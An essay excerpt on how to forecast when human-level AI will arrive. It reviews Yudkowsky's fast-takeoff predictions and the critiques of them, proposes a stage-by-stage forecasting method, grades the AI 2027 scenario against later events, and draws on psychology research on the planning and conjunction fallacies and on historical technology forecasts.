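In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, started an argument online about how quickly AI would advance. He recalled that, when he worked there, he understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Shlegeris thought that many of the institute's other predictions made sense only if this was true.

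Another participant thought it was too soon to call the old picture a mistake. He argued that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and that eight months later two AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. If AI passed Einstein a couple of years after that, he argued, the 2008 scale would look fairly accurate.

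His argument works for mathematics, where the crossing was quick, but it doesn't justify the speeds Yudkowsky had in mind. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson used a shared blog to debate whether generally intelligent AI would be able to improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". They later collected the posts in a book. Yudkowsky thought that at some point AI would improve itself this quickly, in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

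The years since GPT-4 count against the belief that there would be little to see before the jump, but they don't strictly refute the prediction of a jump. Yudkowsky predicted that it would happen at some point, and in the 2023 interview he said it would definitely come once AI was better than people at building AI. A stage lasting several years could still end in a jump lasting several weeks.

### A failure of imagination or of theory

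Yudkowsky's explanation favored his theory of intelligence. By his account, he had pictured the wrong part of the future but understood intelligence well enough to change his model "very little". Several people who know his work think the theory was at fault.

About two hours after the failure review, Patel told Yudkowsky it bothered him that the theory made one extreme prediction, the death of everyone, and apparently none about the years before. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine an economist who is certain that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years but cannot name anything that will happen first. Einstein's theory, by contrast, had earned trust through a modest prediction that the astronomer Arthur Eddington could check.

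Yudkowsky asked which other theory had done better at predicting the last three years of AI. He then said that end states are easier to predict than the complicated paths that lead to them. Someone playing against AlphaGo can predict that AlphaGo will win without being able to predict the moves. He also said that biologists can explain an organ very well once they have seen it, but could seldom have predicted it from Darwin's theory of natural selection alone.

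The AlphaGo example shows that people can have good reasons to be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But they are confident that AlphaGo will win because they have seen it win before and because the rules of Go define winning. Nobody has observed a superintelligence. The example also doesn't help much with predicting a date, since a spectator who is sure that AlphaGo will win may have no idea whether it needs 150 moves or 300.

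His answer to Patel is also in tension with his earlier failure review. In the review, he said he had been led astray by how easy the endpoint was to picture, but with Patel he treated the ease of predicting the endpoint as a reason to trust him. Both claims can be true, because picturing an outcome is different from predicting it, but people find it hard to tell which one they are doing because an outcome they picture vividly feels likely.

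Hanson had challenged the theory in 2008. Yudkowsky's typical scenario at that time, which Garfinkel quotes from the debate, was "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program that quickly surpasses everyone once it is clever enough to rewrite itself. The theory implies that the partial stage is short, because the program isn't much use to anybody until it can improve itself, and soon after that it is finished. Hanson expected many separate systems and thought Yudkowsky underrated how much computing power and accumulated content they would need.

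Garfinkel thinks the years since have fitted Hanson's view better, because progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Yudkowsky said in the 2023 interview that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own forecast was. By his account, Hanson had imagined systems that people craft by hand for each subject, while he had imagined one carefully designed system that learns. The learning system that worked was even simpler and had more layers. He thought the writer Gwern Branwen had predicted this better than either of them.

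Yudkowsky was closer on generality. The same model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems, which Hanson did not expect. But Hanson was closer on cost, which matters more to how long the partial stage lasts. If the next improvement requires another training run that takes months and costs a billion dollars, AI cannot get from half the abilities to all of them over a weekend. Patel also raised this in the interview, and Yudkowsky answered that it would stop mattering once AI could design its own successors better than people can.

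Ngo found a related gap in Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky had expected AI to become powerful by improving itself. In another of their conversations, the two discussed how deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, had produced powerful abilities without any self-improvement. If AI had become powerful the way Yudkowsky expected, much less time would have passed between the first impressive systems and the last.

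Christiano made the most direct case for a long partial stage. In a 2018 essay, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that it will already transform the world. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the essay line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that there is always some earlier version, but thought that it often does almost nothing. In one of his examples, the first nuclear pile could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. In another, the Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the final one. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He saw an odd,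 shallow kind of generality in GPT-3, but doubted that AI like it would get past regulators and spread through the whole economy before researchers came across the deeper kind.

This is a problem for his diagnosis. Eighteen months before the failure review, he could already see the partial stage and wrote pages about why it would not amount to much, so he had not simply failed to imagine it.

Other people imagined AI with uneven abilities and still didn't expect that stage to last. In a 2016 discussion of definitions of human-level AI, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety work, pointed out that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation on any list, it will probably be vastly better than people at most of the others. Even so, it thought AI might seem to "woosh" past most thresholds for human-level AI, unless the abilities that matter most for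 self-improvement came last. Two forecasters can picture the same uneven abilities and disagree by decades about how long the unevenness will last, because they disagree about what will drive progress.

Garfinkel acknowledged in his original post that his examples were cherry-picked. After a long discussion with readers, he narrowed his claim about the speed of AI progress, saying his main point was that the arguments of the 2000s had too many gaps to justify very high confidence in a sudden jump. He still believed that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. Ngo agreed about the overconfidence but objected to the post because he saw a mixed record as "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.

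One participant in the 2025 discussion reread part of Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano and scored it slightly in Christiano's favour, because Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI. But Yudkowsky had given better odds on the Olympiad gold medal.

Theory probably explains more of the error than imagination does. A person who believes that intelligence has a core, and that AI with the core will soon redesign itself, will draw a short human range and see no reason to study it. The 2008 scale can't even show the partial stage, because a single point on a line can't represent an AI that is far ahead of people in calculus and far behind them in remembering yesterday. Another participant in the 2025 discussion said that the label "intelligence" on the axis had aged worst, because it was getting harder to believe in a single quantity of that name.

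A lack of imagination was still partly to blame, given what Yudkowsky told Ngo. If he really couldn't tell from his model what AI would be able to do before AGI, he also couldn't tell that the stage before AGI would be short. He should have spread his probability over stages of a month, a year and twenty years, but he admits that he hardly thought about the long ones.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If Yudkowsky merely forgot the middle stage, he could have fixed his forecast by describing it. If his theory was wrong, he would have described the stage in more detail but still made it far too short, unless he had also asked at each step what would have to be true for AI to stay there.

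## How to describe the stages before human-level AI

Anna has a test for human-level AI and a spread of dates for passing it, but she has written nothing about the years in between. She can fill them in with five steps:

1. List the abilities that the threshold requires.
2. Put them in the order in which AI will probably get them.
3. Describe the world when AI has only the first few, including what could keep it there.
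4. Name a sign of each stage that an outsider could observe.
5. Give each stage a range of dates.

If Anna orders the stages by how hard people find each ability, she will put calculus long after remembering what a customer said yesterday, but GPT-5 could do calculus and couldn't remember the customer. She would probably do better to order them by how easily AI companies can train models on each ability. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that companies got useful AI agents by training models on mathematics, coding and web-research problems. AI will often learn to do work that a computer can mark before work that only an experienced person can judge.

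The third step guards against Yudkowsky's error. If Anna has to name something that could keep AI at each stage, she has to at least consider that AI might stay there for years.

For the fourth step, she needs to know what kind of event she is looking for, because a stage that mixes several kinds has no clear beginning. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until an AI has some ability, until it affects the physical world, and until people can no longer change course.

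### Software engineering as an example

Suppose software engineering is one of Anna's 20 occupations. She wants to describe how AI agents, meaning programs that work through a task by themselves, might take it over.

AI has already reached one stage. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million by September 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The next stage may be further off than this revenue suggests. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI, and about nine minutes for Google.

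Anna's table might look like this. The future dates are invented, and show the years by which she thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI will have reached each stage.

| AI agents can | Programmers spend their time | What could keep AI here | Observable sign | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code under close supervision | Checking each change | Agents lose their way in longer jobs | A coding agent earns $500 million a year | Reached in 2025 |
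| Finish one-hour jobs alone | Handing out small jobs and checking results | Agents forget what they learned last week | An AI company's records show 80% success on real one-hour tasks | 2027, 2028, 2031 |
| Finish week-long projects alone | Directing several projects at once | Mistakes in large systems surface months later | Agents pass 60% of secret week-long software tasks | 2028, 2032, 2050 |
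| Replace a company's programmers | Deciding what to build, or in other jobs | Good decisions depend on knowing the customers | In a six-month trial, a team with AI and no programmers beats one with programmers and no AI | 2028, 2034, 2060 |

The last row is close to Kokotajlo's "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human engineers. Nobody can observe that preference unless a company has to choose between them, so Anna has replaced this criterion with a trial.

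The table also lets her check her original forecast. Her threshold requires AI to pass at least 60% of the week-long tasks in every occupation, so AI can't cross it before reaching the third row. In every year *t*, therefore,

P(week-long software projects by *t*) ≥ P(human-level AI by *t*).

She gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2070. Her dates for week-long projects, in the third row, are at least as early at each of those probabilities. A median of 2040 for week-long projects would have conflicted with her 2036 median for human-level AI, and she would have had to change one of them.

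Anna gives the last two rows the same 10% date, which may not be a mistake. If agents can finish week-long projects as early as 2028, it will probably be because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the next stage might follow within months. If progress is slower, the gap between the two stages could last a decade. Because the gap depends on the pace of progress, she should not treat the difference between two medians as the length of a stage.

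### Whether imagining the steps helps

The psychologists Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor compared imagining the steps toward a goal with imagining the outcome in *From Thought to Action* (1999). For five to seven days before a midterm exam, some students imagined themselves studying well, some imagined getting a good grade, some did both, and a control group did neither. Imagining the studying, but not the grade, led students to study more and get better grades, partly because they planned better and were less anxious.

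This is weak support for describing the stages. The students who pictured studying then studied, but Anna can't change when AI agents arrive by picturing them every morning for a week. A 2021 meta-analysis by Cole and colleagues has the same limitation. Across 123 comparisons, it found that mental simulation changed people's behaviour by about half a standard deviation on average, but a forecaster needs to know whether it makes predictions more accurate.

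In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied how accurately people predict when they will finish a task. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. The researchers asked 37 psychology students, all near the end of an honours thesis, when they would finish. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

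| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found similar optimism in 1997 among Canadians predicting when they would file their tax returns.

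Unfortunately for Anna, people who make this error have usually imagined the steps. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how they would do the task and hardly at all about how earlier tasks had gone. Making a plan may not help, since a plan usually includes only what is supposed to happen. In a later study of Christmas shopping, Buehler and Griffin found that people who drew up a detailed plan predicted an earlier finish than others but didn't finish any earlier.

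Justin Kruger and Matt Evans got a more encouraging result in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004). They asked people how long it would take to do their holiday shopping, get ready for a date, format a document or prepare food. Those who first listed the parts of the task, which psychologists call unpacking, gave longer and less biased estimates. The effect was larger for tasks with more parts. Listing everyone who needs a gift probably reminds the shopper of someone she had forgotten, whereas planning to shop on Saturday afternoon may not.

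However, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found in 2014 that unpacking a task could lengthen time estimates, shorten them or leave them unchanged, depending on which parts people listed. Estimates rose when people listed unusual parts that took a long time and fell when the unusual parts were quick.

These results only partly apply to technology. Anna isn't building the AI herself, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. AI forecasts loosely fit this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Trained forecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, and even AI experts had underestimated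 it. If Anna's forecast is like a typical outsider's, pushing all her dates back to correct for the planning fallacy might make it worse.

A thesis also has one route to completion, whose parts the student must finish in order. Human-level AI could arrive by several routes, and listing alternative routes to an event makes it seem more likely instead of more distant. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 with causes of death. When they asked students what share of Americans die from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%.

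So a forecaster's date will tend to be late if they list ten obstacles and early if they list ten ways around them. Anna should make both lists, in about equal detail. The column on what could keep AI at each stage lists the obstacles, so she still needs to add how companies might get past each one.

### A history of 2026 written in 2021

Kokotajlo tried something like this procedure in *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued one year at a time. Most stories are written backwards from an ending, he observed, but events don't happen in that order.

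His most successful prediction was the sequence of stages. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, which would then improve their answers by writing "notes to self", now called chain of thought. He thought developers would later combine chatbots into "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks, in which several AIs call on one another and check one another's work. He also expected growing excitement and revenue through 2023, training runs that cost over $100 million, and an age of AI assistants beginning in 2026.

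He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His misses were often about what people would do with the technology:

- He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives eventually using separate sets of online services. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he is unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda has been.
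- He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they ran late and the shortage got worse.
- He thought companies would create agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They used mathematics and coding problems instead.
- He expected assistants to play video games with their users. He hadn't worked out how much it would cost to process the images, or how little extra revenue it would bring in.
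- He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his account the number is already in the billions.

Astral Codex Ten also notes two events that came earlier than Kokotajlo said they would. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

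Collier, who reviewed *What 2026 looks like* with Kokotajlo, called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had written in the essay that he fully expected the world to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held the divergence against him to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

That is a fair challenge to a critic, but it doesn't show how good the method is. People still discuss this essay because it turned out well. To judge the method, somebody would have to collect and grade the other detailed histories people wrote around 2021, including the forgotten ones.

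The essay is stronger evidence that writing out the steps makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings until he was writing. Companies now give different answers to that question, and Anthropic has written a long document to shape how its models think of themselves.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

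*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with a larger team and more numbers. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. In the published version, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. For each number, it compared how fast the world had moved with how fast the scenario had moved. A score of 100% meant that events were on schedule, and 50% meant that they were going half as fast. The overall result was about 65%. These are some of the predictions:

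| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at the rate for late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team combined its scores. The team averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the overall score. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

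One of the scores also depends on whether the prediction is taken from the team's model or from the graph it published, which differed from the model because of an error. METR measures the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time. This length was growing at 104% of the pace in the model but only 66% of the pace in the graph. Readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so 66% is the fairer score for the forecast they received.

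The team then used the overall grade to adjust its dates. The story had coding automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% speed, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the automation of coding to late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, it settled on mid-2028 for the automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

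Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, putting events at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of the rise may be due to AI Futures Project dropping some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow.

The written predictions did better than the numerical ones, although some were easy to make. As the scenario predicted, AI assistants for personal tasks struggled to find users in 2025, and coding agents took off. But its account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules was already true when the scenario came out. A reader of the grades also complained that the team had predicted companies would "frequently" update their models without specifying what that meant.

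In the section on mid-2026, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes getting more computing power. The team saw no sign of this. It also admitted that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security it had predicted for OpenBrain by then. Its largest numerical error was in forecasting how much the public would care about AI, where the survey it had chosen showed no change.

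Outsiders who have checked parts of the scenario disagree about whether it is too fast or too slow, mostly because they disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research. The rest of the scenario depends on that speedup. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained the low grade of 17% on this measure. The team had mostly revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and less so its estimate of how fast that help was growing, so a bad grade can mean that the forecaster misjudged the present.

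In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR's November report on Anthropic was right, AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its rate in earlier years. This would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive of their own models. The forecasters all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

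Naam concludes nearly the opposite. He finds that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is a little harsh, since the scenario used METR's measure of task length and its authors had warned that real work might differ. He also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano traced much of the recent acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR puts the total speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times, so the claim of a five-month lead is fragile.

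None of these grades yet covers the most disputed part of *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The team's method for correcting its dates also assumes that events will follow the same path at a constant fraction of the predicted speed. In the ten-ability example, the first five abilities take 6.5 years on average. Someone who saw them arrive in that time and assumed the same pace would expect all ten after 13 years, but the average is 29. A forecaster who adjusts dates this way has to ask whether the remaining stages are harder than the ones AI has already passed.

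### Why a detailed story seems too likely

The main objection to writing forecasts as stories is that detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

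One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then completely suspend relations in the same year. The first group's geometric mean was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

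The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The analysts probably made this mistake because only the description with the invasion gave them a reason for the two countries to break off relations.

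A stage-by-stage forecast can easily lead to the same mistake, since each stage gives a reason to expect the next. Kokotajlo told Collier that when people game out a possibility they had dismissed, they may find that "each of these steps makes perfect sense". They may be right about every step and still greatly overestimate the chance of the whole story. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps, it is about 11%.

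Kokotajlo, who writes these scenarios, told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague account is more likely to be correct, but he thought it worth giving specific hypotheses even when each one is unlikely. This is a good reason to write such stories, but it isn't a reason to believe any particular one.

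*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which help readers see that the outcome isn't settled. The story splits only after AI has become very capable, so the two endings don't help readers with the date. A forecaster who is unsure about dates has to branch the story much earlier and give each branch a probability.

Suppose Anna wants to estimate the chance that AI can replace a company's programmers by the end of 2031. She first gives a 20% chance that agents can finish week-long projects by the end of 2029. If they can, she gives a 60% chance that this greatly speeds up AI research.

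| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of replacement by 2031 in that branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long projects by 2029, and research speeds up | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| Week-long projects by 2029, but research doesn't speed up | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| No week-long projects by 2029 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.300 |

The first branch makes the best story because each event leads to the next, but the chance that all of it happens is only about 11%. The dullest branch, in which not much happens until 2030, adds more to the total probability than the other two combined. If Anna had written only the first branch, she might have believed it and given a probability near 90%. Or she might have multiplied the probabilities of its steps, got 11%, and forgotten that AI could replace programmers in other ways.

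A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each later step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Anna may think it unlikely today that AI research will speed up a lot, but she should think it much more likely if agents are already finishing week-long projects. If she uses today's figure for that case, the probability she gets by multiplying the steps together will be too low.

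Counting cases instead of judging a single story may also help. Researchers often find that fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when asked how many cases out of 100 fit each description. Anna can imagine 100 futures and count 20 in which agents finish week-long projects by the end of 2029. In 14 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, AI can replace a company's programmers by the end of 2031.

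She can also use the branches to update her forecast for 2031 when 2029 ends. If agents have passed the week-long test by then, she should raise it from 30% to 70%. If they haven't, she should lower it to 20%.

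## What past inventions and past AI forecasts show

Anna got all her probabilities by thinking about AI. She could also look at how well people predicted earlier inventions and how often similarly ambitious projects succeed. Yudkowsky has used the history of technology to argue that hardly anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive, while other researchers have used it to calculate a date.

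### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

In 2017 some AI researchers thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet, and that the work could start once AGI was close. Yudkowsky replied in an essay that they would have no way of knowing when it was close.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to react because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He predicted that there would be many signs of AGI approaching but that none would work like a fire alarm, because people would be able to dispute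 every sign short of AGI itself.

Yudkowsky begins his argument about dates with inventors who misjudged their own work. By his account, Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky thinks that people who don't know how to do something feel much the same about it whether it is fifty years away or two, so they say "fifty years" in both cases.

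Most people are also in a worse position than Fermi to predict when an invention will arrive. It arrives when the best-informed people in the world know enough to make it, but everyone else has to judge from their own, more limited knowledge. While Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project could easily have thought that nuclear power was decades away.

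Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole field can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five. A researcher who spends months getting a program to work therefore learns little about how hard the same job will be in ten years.

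Yudkowsky once tested a panel of famous researchers who had agreed at a conference that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Metaculus later used in its first AGI question. The best programs then scored 50–60%. A few months later one reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky suggested that the researcher might be getting nervous about the prediction.

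The forecaster was right, but only narrowly. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in early 2019, and a program passed 90% that summer, after the two years were up. An equally confident forecast of five years would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky thought people could rarely be confident about the timing of a big invention more than a year or two ahead, and he did not conclude that AGI was near. His prediction that people would dispute every sign that it was near has held up so far, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra shows.

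### What Wright and Fermi actually said

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky writes that Wilbur Wright predicted powered flight was fifty years away. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the figure as a thousand years, and both figures have a source.

Wilbur himself gave the fifty-year figure. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, a collection of sayings about flying, he told the Aéro Club de France in November 1908 that he had said to Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". He added that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction since. About six months later, the aviator Charles Rolls gave a similar account at a London banquet where the brothers were guests. According to the Daily Telegraph's *The Brothers Wright*, Rolls said the brothers had expected success in fifty to a hundred years, and certainly not in their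 own lifetime.

The thousand-year figure comes from the brothers' authorised biography, in which Wilbur makes the remark on the way home from Kitty Hawk. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* attributes this version to Orville's memory and suggests that it grew in the retelling. It also quotes Wilbur's own recollection of predicting that people would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so his recollection is consistent with fifty years and makes the thousand look like an exaggeration. A gloomy prediction made a better story once the brothers had succeeded, and all of these accounts date from after that.

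The circumstances matter more than the number. The 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the Wright brothers had calculated, and they considered the season a failure. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes, and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Their next glider made more than a thousand flights in September and October 1902. On 3 December 1902 they wrote to nearly a dozen companies asking for an eight-horsepower engine.

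So Wilbur's despair lasted a few months. Someone who asked him for a date at the end of 1902, a year before the first powered flight, would probably have got a good answer. The public's forecasts were worse. The supplement quotes a New York Times article, published two months and eight days before the Wrights flew, which predicted that mathematicians and mechanics would need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine. Both facts support Yudkowsky's point that the people doing the work know more than anyone else, but they also suggest that a forecaster who could talk to those people, or see their letters to engine makers, would have had some warning.

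The Fermi story rests on the memory of Leo Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi. Szilard recalled hearing from the physicist Isidor Rabi that Fermi's response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" The two went to ask Fermi why. He said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would release neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

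Fermi gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, which isn't a forecast of when one would happen. As Yudkowsky wrote, that left 90% against. But one surprise at 10% doesn't prove that Fermi judged badly, just as one missed 90% range didn't prove that Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power, if possible, was fifty years off. That would be a forecast of a date, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost the reference.

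Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is another favourite example because he dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he stressed that he meant only with the means and knowledge of the time. He was literally right, but the qualification was of very little use as a guide to the future, because Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that September, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*.

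### How often technology forecasts fail

Even if all the stories are accurate, Anna can't use them to work out how much to trust a researcher who says that AGI is fifty years away. She needs to know how often researchers say "fifty years" when an invention really is that far off, and how often they say it when the invention is two years off. If both frequencies are 80%, she has no reason to change her odds. If they are 80% and 20%, she should multiply the odds of the long wait over the short one by four. Wright's case shows only that the second frequency isn't zero.

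Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that people had also been right when they said flight was decades away. But he chose cases in which the experts were too pessimistic, and it is just as easy to find experts who were too optimistic. Yudkowsky himself expected a singularity by 2020.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, made a different objection in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agreed with Yudkowsky that people tend to be less cautious in front of others, but she doubted that fire alarms work the way he says, since people often ignore them. In one experiment, participants went on filling in forms while the alarm rang. She also noted that climate change, the hole in the ozone layer and the risks of recombinant DNA had no single alarm. Evidence built up, a few people spoke early and risked embarrassment, and others gradually joined them. If she is right, governments could begin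 to act on AI without everybody ever agreeing at one moment that it is time.

To measure how often forecasts fail, researchers need a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked raters which of them had happened and published the results in 2002. The raters judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the steady fall in the cost of computing.

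Innovations that are "very likely" should happen more than half the time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident overall. Their success with computers is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, though many of those forecasts were about things that cheaper computers would make possible almost automatically. All 100 forecasts had the same deadline, a third of a century away. A forecast that something would happen by 2000 counts as correct whether it happened in 1970 or 1999, so the study provides little evidence about how well people predict dates.

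In a 2013 study that looked at dates more directly, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared nine features of technology forecasts, including who had made them and by what method. Only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, had the most accurate dates. Forecasts by experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but their dates were less accurate.

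This fits the difference between Yudkowsky's easy calls and hard calls. It doesn't fit the impression his anecdotes give, because Fye and her colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. They may have undercounted the forecasts that were too early, because researchers can measure how late an event was only once it has happened. An event predicted for 1990 that still hasn't happened may drop out of the comparison.

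The evidence on long-range forecasts is also thin. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed studies of them in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to grade and gave no probabilities. It was also hard to tell how difficult the questions had been, so a forecaster who got 80% right may have been skilled or may have made easy predictions, such as that computers would be faster the next year.

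### Early forecasts of human-level AI

People often cite AI's own record of failed forecasts as a reason to push current dates back. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known failures to their original sources. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some researchers in those years did expect it within a couple of decades.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, left the clearest series:

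| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | An explosion of progress led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970 his date moved from 1978 to 1994, or 16 years later in eight years.

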